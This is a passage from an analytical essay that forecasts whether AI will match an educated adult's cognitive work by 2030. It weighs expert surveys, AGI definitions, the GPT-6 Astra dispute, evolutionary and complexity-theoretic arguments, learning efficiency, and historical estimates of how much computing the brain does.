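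| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
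| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |

The panel's members forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. They gave a year on the assumption that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying the chances by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

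Hassabis expects AGI some twenty years before the panel's experts do. They must disagree about how fast AI will improve, because differences in definition can't explain the gap. If one event can't happen without another, it can't be more likely than the other by any given date. A system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, Einstein's included, could surely outperform a good accountant at accounting. It might be too expensive or not yet on sale, but those obstacles would hardly last two decades.

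*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares different groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. Experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

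The older survey may contain a larger forecasting error. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that about three years later, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI used another model to formalise and verify it.

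This record is a good reason to distrust the panel's later dates, but not to accept Hassabis's as they stand. Multiplying his two to three years by Todd's factor of one to three gives a date between late 2028 and late 2035, and Todd tested the rule only over much shorter periods. Hassabis's forecasts have also changed quickly. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That is consistent with an expected date two or three years away, because five years was an outer limit rather than a best guess, though headline writers often treat the two as the same.

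Legg's minimal AGI is the closest of these events to the claim about 2030, and the claim allows at least a year more than his estimate. Anyone who shares that estimate should probably give the claim better than even odds, unless they think an educated adult's work is much harder than what people typically do.

### A score built from human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that would show how far away it is. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different mental tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, for example, the tests probably draw on a common ability.

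Hendrycks and colleagues took ten areas from this theory, gave each 10 points, and divided those points among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, a system can earn 4 points for working out a hidden rule, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. A system that earned all 100 points would be AGI.

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Most of the gain came from reasoning (0 to 7), mathematics (4 to 10) and hearing (0 to 6). Long-term memory storage stayed at zero. One of the sample questions for that ability requires a system to format a balance sheet to a standard that somebody discussed with it earlier in the week, which is the sort of thing an office worker has to do.

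At a rate of thirty points in about two and a half years, the remaining 43 would come in early 2029, in time for the claim to come true. This projection assumes that the points are equally hard to earn, but nothing suggests that they are, and there was no progress on memory to extrapolate. The total also depends on the decision to add the ten scores. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied them instead, on the view that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, GPT-5 would have scored zero. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* usefully distinguishes the psychological theory, which nobody designed to judge AI, from the tests and weights, which people chose for that purpose. It argues that whoever chose them should disclose how.

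A score of 100% also sets a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents somebody who has mastered everything tested. An ordinary graduate would fall short, so AI could make the claim about 2030 true without reaching 100%.

Developers can also work around a missing ability, for example by giving a model a huge amount of text to consult during each task so that it doesn't need to remember anything between tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this brittle and say it fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A judge of the claim could accept the workaround and mark the system down only on tasks it fails.

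### Events defined by their effects

Forecasters who care mainly about AI's effects on the world can date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of, say, the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a person. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers this term to AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe his proposed measure, which is based on an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer would hire it based on its work without knowing it was an AI. Mann would count AI as transformative once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. This measure still uses human workers as the benchmark, but AI could meet it while failing completely at the other half.

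The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel directly how much AI would change society, using a scale that ranks technologies by their effects. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture, and a further 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% implied for AGI by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average and the second comes from medians, but many of the experts evidently think AI could transform the world before it matches professionals across the board.

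Most governments and businesses need to plan for the effects of machine intelligence, but those effects are hard to date. They depend on laws, prices and habits as well as on the technology, and historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began. Money is easier to measure, but it can mislead. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent.

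Some dangers from AI require neither general ability nor a transformed economy. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack a power grid or carry out AI research without people, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Anyone worried about one of these dangers should forecast that event directly.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used for AI, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had already declared it once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling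 GPUs*.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg called it premature to say that AGI had been achieved. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI had already arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, had used Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

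The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Several didn't help, including Turing's own, for which the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and suggested that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

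The available scores were uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also cautioned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model had generated it. The distinction also matters for the claim about 2030, since a company's best results may come from several systems, none of which can do everything.

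The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has observed that a vague goal causes more dispute as it gets nearer. Legg's two events, minimal and full AGI, show how this can happen. When AGI seemed fifty years away, the gap of three to six years between them made little difference to anybody's plans. For someone who expects minimal AGI in 2027, that gap is longer than the wait for minimal AGI itself. By September 2026, companies also had a good deal of money and prestige that depended on exactly what counted as AGI.

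### A claim that judges could score

The claim that AI will do "all the cognitive work of an ordinary educated adult" has the same weakness as "AGI 2027", though to a lesser degree. A version that judges could score might read:

*Before 1 January 2030, a single AI system will be on sale that, for at least 95% of the kinds of task in each of 50 common desk jobs, produces acceptable work at least as often as graduates with a year's experience in the job.*

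The wording compares how *often* the work is acceptable, not whether each piece is better than a typical graduate's. A typical graduate would lose about half of those direct comparisons, so a system that had to win 95% of them would need to be far better than a typical graduate.

The judges would also need some rules.

- **Tasks.** An independent body chooses jobs that need no professional licence and lists their tasks from records of real work, including projects that take four weeks. Physical tasks don't count.
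- **Marking.** People who would normally receive the work decide whether it is acceptable, without knowing who or what produced it.
- **Help and learning.** The system gets the same documents, instructions and supervision as a new employee. Its developers may not retrain it for a particular office, and some tasks depend on instructions from weeks earlier.
- **Cost.** Running the system costs no more than five times what the employer pays for the same work.
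- **A single system.** The product may call on other models behind the scenes, but the user doesn't have to choose between them.
- **Verdict.** Testing ends by 30 June 2030 and uses the version on sale at the deadline. If nobody has run the tests, a panel appointed in advance votes on the same wording.

Another forecaster could defend different numbers. The 95% threshold matters most, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey suggests that raising it to 99% could move the date by decades. Requiring success at every task would be unfair, since few employees are good at every part of their job, while 90% would let a system fail at one kind of task in ten. The threshold applies to each job separately, so excellent bookkeeping can't make up for hopeless customer service.

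## What the brain's existence proves, and what it leaves open

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and Moravec thought that natural intelligence should likewise make researchers confident that "we can achieve the same in short order". *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes this remark and examines what must be true for the argument to work. One problem is that the brain was as good an existence proof in 1976 as it is now, so it can't by itself be a reason to expect human-level AI by 2030 rather than by 1990 or 2100.

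Other people conclude from the same example that human-level AI must be a long way off, because brains learn from little data, keep learning throughout life and use about as much power as a dim light bulb, while machines don't. Both this argument and the opposite one leave out premises that a forecaster has to find somewhere other than in the brain.

### From possible to soon

When Hassabis calls the brain an existence proof, he is on firm ground as far as possibility goes. Getting from there to a date takes three more steps:

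1. A machine could be generally intelligent too, provided that whatever makes a brain intelligent also works in other materials.
2. Engineers could build that machine, provided that they can find a workable design and afford to train and run it.
3. They will build it before 2030, provided that little enough work remains and they get through it fast enough.

Most AI researchers accept the first step because they regard thinking as a kind of computation, which can run on any suitable hardware. The physicist Roger Penrose is a well-known exception. He suspects that human thought is a process no ordinary computer can carry out (Guerzhoy, 2026, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*).

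The second step is harder. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists set off the first hydrogen bomb in 1952, yet no power station sells electricity from fusion. The difficulty is producing fusion energy inside a power station at a price customers will pay.

For the third step, a forecaster needs evidence about how good AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, and the brain provides none.

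### The evolutionary argument

Some people try to get more out of the example by considering how brains came about. Evolution has no foresight, and it still produced human intelligence, so the problem can't be all that hard. Shulman and Bostrom set out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Producing it was therefore not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
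4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the last. The third has some appeal, because engineers can plan ahead and borrow parts from other designs, while evolution mostly keeps changes that help immediately. But confidence in engineers has to rest on their own record rather than on what evolution achieved. "Before too long" is also much vaguer than the claim about 2030. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who both defended versions of the argument, had this century in mind.

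The second premise looks like the safest of the four, but it doesn't follow from the first. Suppose that a million planets have life, and consider two hypotheses:

- *Easy*: intelligence like ours evolves on 900,000 of them.
- *Hard*: it evolves on exactly one.

Suppose also that you start out thinking the two equally likely. You then take into account that intelligence evolved on Earth. The rule for updating is

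new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if Easy ÷ chance of the observation if Hard).

If Earth were a planet picked at random, the chance of finding intelligence on it would be 0.9 under Easy and 0.000001 under Hard. Finding it would shift the odds in favour of Easy from 1:1 to 900,000:1, and the second premise would be close to certain.

But people can ask the question only on planets where intelligence evolved, so Earth is not a random pick. All 900,000 civilisations under Easy find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, and so does the single civilisation under Hard. The observation is certain either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. This is an observation selection effect, because the way we came to make the observation guaranteed what we would see. The reasoning also holds for Shulman and Bostrom's own version of Hard, which is far more extreme, with intelligence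 on one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. It follows from the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. The rival Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Easy has 900,000 times as many civilisations, so under this assumption the odds go back to 900,000 to 1.

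The Self-Indication Assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but few forecasters would want their estimate to depend on a principle that can outweigh almost any discovery in biology. With the figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, someone who accepted the assumption would remain almost certain of Easy even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard by a trillion trillion to one.

### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

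Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the way forward is to look for observations that our own existence didn't guarantee, such as intelligence in crows or octopuses. Intelligence among our own ancestors doesn't qualify, because we had to find it there.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

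Suppose one hypothesis implies that complex learning and tool use evolve outside the observers' own lineage on 80% of planets with observers, and another implies that this happens on 1%. Finding these abilities in octopuses favours the first hypothesis by 80 to 1. The selection effect doesn't cancel this evidence, because we could have existed even if octopuses had never evolved these abilities.

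These animals are therefore good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out several ways that luck could still have played a part. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a single origin, which could have been a fluke. Similarly, all eyes use the same family of proteins, inherited from a common ancestor, although they seem to have evolved separately in many lineages. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't extend to human level, much as improving a chess program's play can't turn it into a general reasoner.

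The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence may also have required luck. Human-level intelligence appeared only once on Earth, but that is weak evidence that the step is difficult. The first species to take it tends to occupy the niche and drive out its rivals, so we would probably see only one even if the step were easy.

The timing of evolution is a separate clue to how hard intelligence was to evolve. A step is "hard" if it would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order, few planets complete them all in time, and about *f*ⁿ of those that do will finish within the first fraction *f* of the period. Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion still to come, so people appeared after about four fifths of the period. With seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷)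 of successful planets would finish this early, compared with only about one in five billion if there were a hundred.

The evolution of intelligence probably didn't depend on a long chain of lucky accidents, or "hard steps". Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But a few hard steps overall remain plausible. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves much earlier in Earth's history.

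This evidence moderately supports the evolutionary argument. It makes it less likely that human intelligence arose through extraordinary luck, and so removes one reason for giving human-level AI a tiny probability. It doesn't favour any particular decade, and somebody judging the claim about 2030 can learn far more from existing AI systems than from octopus intelligence.

### A claimed proof that learning can't get there

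Some cognitive scientists accept that thinking is computation and still deny that engineers can reproduce it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "possible in principle bakes no bread". They say they have proved that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. If they were right, this would be a strong reason to doubt the claim about 2030.

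Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each item pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. From these examples, Dr Ingenia has to produce a program *A*, no larger than a given size, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε.

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. If there are 100 possible replies to a remark and a person might give any of five of them, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only a little better. Her method also needs to produce such a program only some of the time.

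The proof links this task to an artificial puzzle. You get strings of zeros and ones, each labeled "yes" or "no", and a guarantee that either a small program can predict every label or no small program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. You could give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the program it produced. You could then tell whether the labels were predictable by checking whether the program beat chance. This would efficiently solve a puzzle that no efficient method can solve, so Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia can't have such a learning method.

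In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy explains the gap in the proof. The labelled strings can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, while Dr Ingenia's data follow the patterns of human behaviour, so a method could work well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary strings. The proof shows that no method can efficiently learn *every* pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

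Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The argument works just as well as before, yet programs learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same proof would also show that no program can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns. People can encrypt messages, for instance, and nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. But a system could do an office job without that ability. A more interesting repair would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learner could start with assumptions that suit it. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

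Children learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, which shows that a system with the right starting point can learn human behaviour. Evolution gave children a good starting point, however, and their success doesn't show that engineers can find an equally good one.

In the later paper, Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could efficiently produce a creature with human language, then either a central assumption of computer science is false or people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. The second possibility is the Hard hypothesis again, with the same selection effect explaining why we don't notice. Van Rooij and colleagues can partly answer this argument, since evolution didn't work by learning from recordings of human behaviour. But engineers aren't limited to that method either, since they also train programs on problems where a computer can check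 the answer.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect the objection that AI already seems to do what they call infeasible. They reply that today's systems are "decoys", which fail in a vast number of situations nobody has tested, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. It is hard to see what result could count against that view. Even if their theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would describe how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but not how complex they must be before the difficulty is prohibitive. An accountant's job could fall well below that level. The claim about 2030 requires only acceptable work, which a system could produce while behaving quite unlike a person.

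### Birds and aircraft

The argument from missing abilities is that human-level AI isn't near because brains can do something machines can't. It is less ambitious than a proof of infeasibility, and more persuasive. To apply it to the claim about 2030, a forecaster needs two further premises: that an educated adult's work requires the missing ability, and that machines won't acquire it by then.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in the 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's sophistication is very weak evidence that useful AI has to be equally sophisticated. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complicated, efficient and hard to understand, even where something simple and wasteful would do the job.

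Flight is the main example. A bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs a few hundred grams, can fly more than 13,000 kilometres without stopping to eat. It also repairs its own wings and reproduces. No aircraft can do all of this, and a sceptic in 1900 could have accurately listed many abilities that birds had and flying machines lacked. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with almost all of those abilities still missing. They needed enough lift, enough control and an engine that was powerful for its weight.

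The comparison with flight has limits. Kokotajlo chose a case in which engineers succeeded, but nature contains plenty of things they can't yet match, such as a fly's ability to feed itself and reproduce at that size. It was also easy to tell when a machine had flown, and engineers had a fair idea of the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of which parts of human intelligence an office job requires. Flight does show that listing the abilities machines lack isn't enough to prove they can't do the work. Each missing ability needs its own argument that the work can't be done without it.

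### Energy

Energy use is the clearest example of a difference between brains and machines that matters for how closely machines resemble people but hardly matters for the claim. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours over the first 18 years of life. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 language models, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of work by chips rated at 700 watts each. That is about 22 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 7,000 times as much, not counting the power for cooling.

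At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, however, the electricity for those chips would cost about $2.2 million. Meta pays that bill once, and any number of people can then use the model, whereas each new accountant has to be raised and trained individually.

Running costs matter more, but the limit of five times what an employer pays is generous. For an accountant who costs $50 an hour, the limit is $250 an hour. That would buy 2,500 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as a brain uses in 14 years. Chips and buildings cost money too, which leaves less for electricity, but a system could be thousands of times less efficient than a brain and stay within the limit.

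Energy matters more for other forecasts. Replacing most of the world's office workers would require running a huge number of copies of a model at once, and a shortage of power stations could delay that for years. The shortage could also slow the training of larger models and so indirectly affect the date in the claim, but that would be a reason to study electricity supply rather than brains.

### Learning from few examples

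The gap in data is even larger. Homes vary a lot, but a child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 130 million by the age of 18. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A token is typically about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 11 trillion words, or 85,000 times what the child has heard.

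The comparison slightly favors the child. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, and no 18-year-old knows all of that. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap in data. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk without any visual input, and they do it with far less language than the internet contains.

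People seem to learn far more from each example than machines do. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* includes data efficiency in its list and notes that people often learn from one or two examples, or even none. Sceptics argue that work is full of situations nobody has met before, and that if a machine needs thousands of examples of each, it will always be behind.

Whether that follows depends on what kind of learning the work requires. A model has to learn English grammar and double-entry bookkeeping only once, during training, and developers have all the text they need for both. Learning them inefficiently makes training more expensive but does no other harm. Inefficiency becomes an obstacle when the examples don't exist, as with the habits of a particular firm.

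Some researchers think models can already learn quickly in a different way, because they can often pick up an idea from a few examples in the prompt without further training. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubts this, and suggests that models may pick up only ideas that appeared in their training. Otherwise, they should have been able to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles, which give just a few examples of an unfamiliar rule. That evidence was already mixed, because in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original set of puzzles, though it had trained on some of the public ones and used an enormous amount of computing for each answer.

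The same essay gives four examples of efficient human learning: learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule in an ARC puzzle, learning a new job, and spotting the trick that solves a difficult mathematical problem. It then raises the possibility that these aren't one skill. Machines have since made very different amounts of progress on them, which suggests that they aren't.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a model can find something new in mathematics, since nobody could have put the answer in its training data. If language models only recombine what they have read, as people used to say, then recombination can achieve much more than most of those people supposed.

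Driving is a more mixed case. Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers on more than half a million trips a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers had. Engineers achieved this without building a system that can learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, as a teenager does. But in the same month California barred the cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic, a signal most teenagers would have understood.

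Driving isn't desk work, so it is only indirect evidence about the claim. It suggests that a system that makes up for slow learning with a vast amount of experience will do very well on ordinary days and make some strange mistakes on unusual ones. Whether such a system does an educated adult's work depends on how often the unusual days come and how serious the mistakes are. The rule that 95% of the kinds of task in each job must meet the standard leaves a little room for such mistakes.

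### Learning on the job

Of the three missing abilities, continual learning seems the most likely to be necessary. It is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills over months of work without losing the old ones. People do this without trying, but a standard language model's internal connections stay fixed after training, while customers use it. The model can use information in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the model itself.

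Developers can work around this by letting a model keep notes and reread them, having it search a firm's records before it answers, or retraining it every few months. Notes work well for facts, such as how a new employer wants invoices filed.

Notes work less well for skill. An editor who has worked with the same writer for a year has a sense of what that writer will accept, but could write down only part of it. Written instructions for riding a bicycle are incomplete in the same way. If much of an ordinary desk job depends on this kind of skill, a system that relies on notes will keep performing like a clever temp on the first day and will fall behind graduates who have had a year to learn.

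Nobody has measured how much desk work is like this, and the available evidence is mixed. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that by November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. That is more than three working days, so models can evidently keep track of their work for longer than a single sitting. But METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks with answers a computer can check. A system could do very well on them, starting afresh each time, without getting any better at a particular job between January and June.

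A useful experiment would have a system and a group of graduates do the same job in a real office for six months, with no retraining of the system, and compare how much each improved between the first month and the sixth. If the system improved about as much as the graduates, the lack of brain-like learning would no longer be a reason to doubt the claim. If it didn't improve and they did, developers would have until the end of 2029 to find a better method than notes. Three years is a short time to get a new method from a first paper to a product on sale, but it's not impossible. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020.

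## Estimating how much computing the brain does

For decades, forecasters who used the brain to predict when human-level AI would arrive usually started by estimating how much computing the brain does. They then extended the trend in computer prices to find when an affordable machine could do as much, and expected human-level AI at about that time.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) compares estimates that vary by more than a billionfold, from 10¹² to over 10²¹ FLOP/s.

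### Turing's billion digits

Alan Turing measured the brain by its storage capacity rather than its speed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) cites estimates of between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing inclined to the lower values, and thought that the brain used most of its storage to retain visual impressions and very little for higher thought. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits for the imitation game, his test by conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with that much storage would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes.

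A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a new home computer in 2000, so Turing was right about the hardware. But no program in 2000 could converse convincingly. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model, then say which was which. When the model was Meta's Llama 3.1, instructed to play a human character, people were right only 44% of the time. The version tested has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, 6,500 times Turing's figure, though a smaller model might have done as well.

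Turing recognised that the difficulty lay in writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could write the necessary billion in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He thought it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and then teach it, though nobody could say how long the teaching would take.

### Moravec's retina

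In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions, and found it hopelessly slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding instead that AI needed enormously more speed and memory.

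To find out how much more, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the few pieces of the nervous system whose job engineers had already programmed computers to do. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore comes to

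1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which made it worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons gives a factor of 1,000 and puts the brain at one million MIPS, which the largest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded. Moravec argued for using volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. The volume is also uncertain. Carlsmith quotes a larger measurement of the retina, which reduces the factor to about 4,000. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For instance, it anticipates where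 a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it beat Kasparov in 1997, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But if his estimate had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. How much computing chess requires also depends heavily on the program. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second when it won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires in 2009.

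To estimate the date, Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, reasoning that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer just to imitate one person. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS, so the target was nearly 18 doublings away. Programs would reach it in about 2015 if computing power doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec settled on the 2020s, and expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

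He was about right. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a $2,000 gaming card that does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second.

### Kurzweil's connections

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected an ordinary personal computer to reach this by about 2020. He has long predicted that a machine will pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029.

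Bostrom (1998) used similar arithmetic in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* to estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. That deadline has not yet passed, but Kurzweil's deadline for hardware has. In 2020 a $10,000 AI chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Kurzweil was wrong about the price of computing by a factor of about a thousand.

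He was probably wrong about the brain too. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second in short bursts, but they don't have enough energy to do it all the time. One study that Carlsmith relies on calculated that if each neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fired an average of just 1.8 times a second, this would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If each of Kurzweil's connections did one calculation a second instead of 200, his total would fall to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. The agreement is partly luck, since both totals depend on inputs that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

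### Counting signals across synapses

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be *enough* for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task the brain can do, which is a more careful question than his predecessors asked. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs when you know of only one other bridge. Counting the bricks in the old bridge gives you a number that is sufficient, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

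His main method follows the signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to junctions called synapses, where the spike makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. The estimate is

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
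| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

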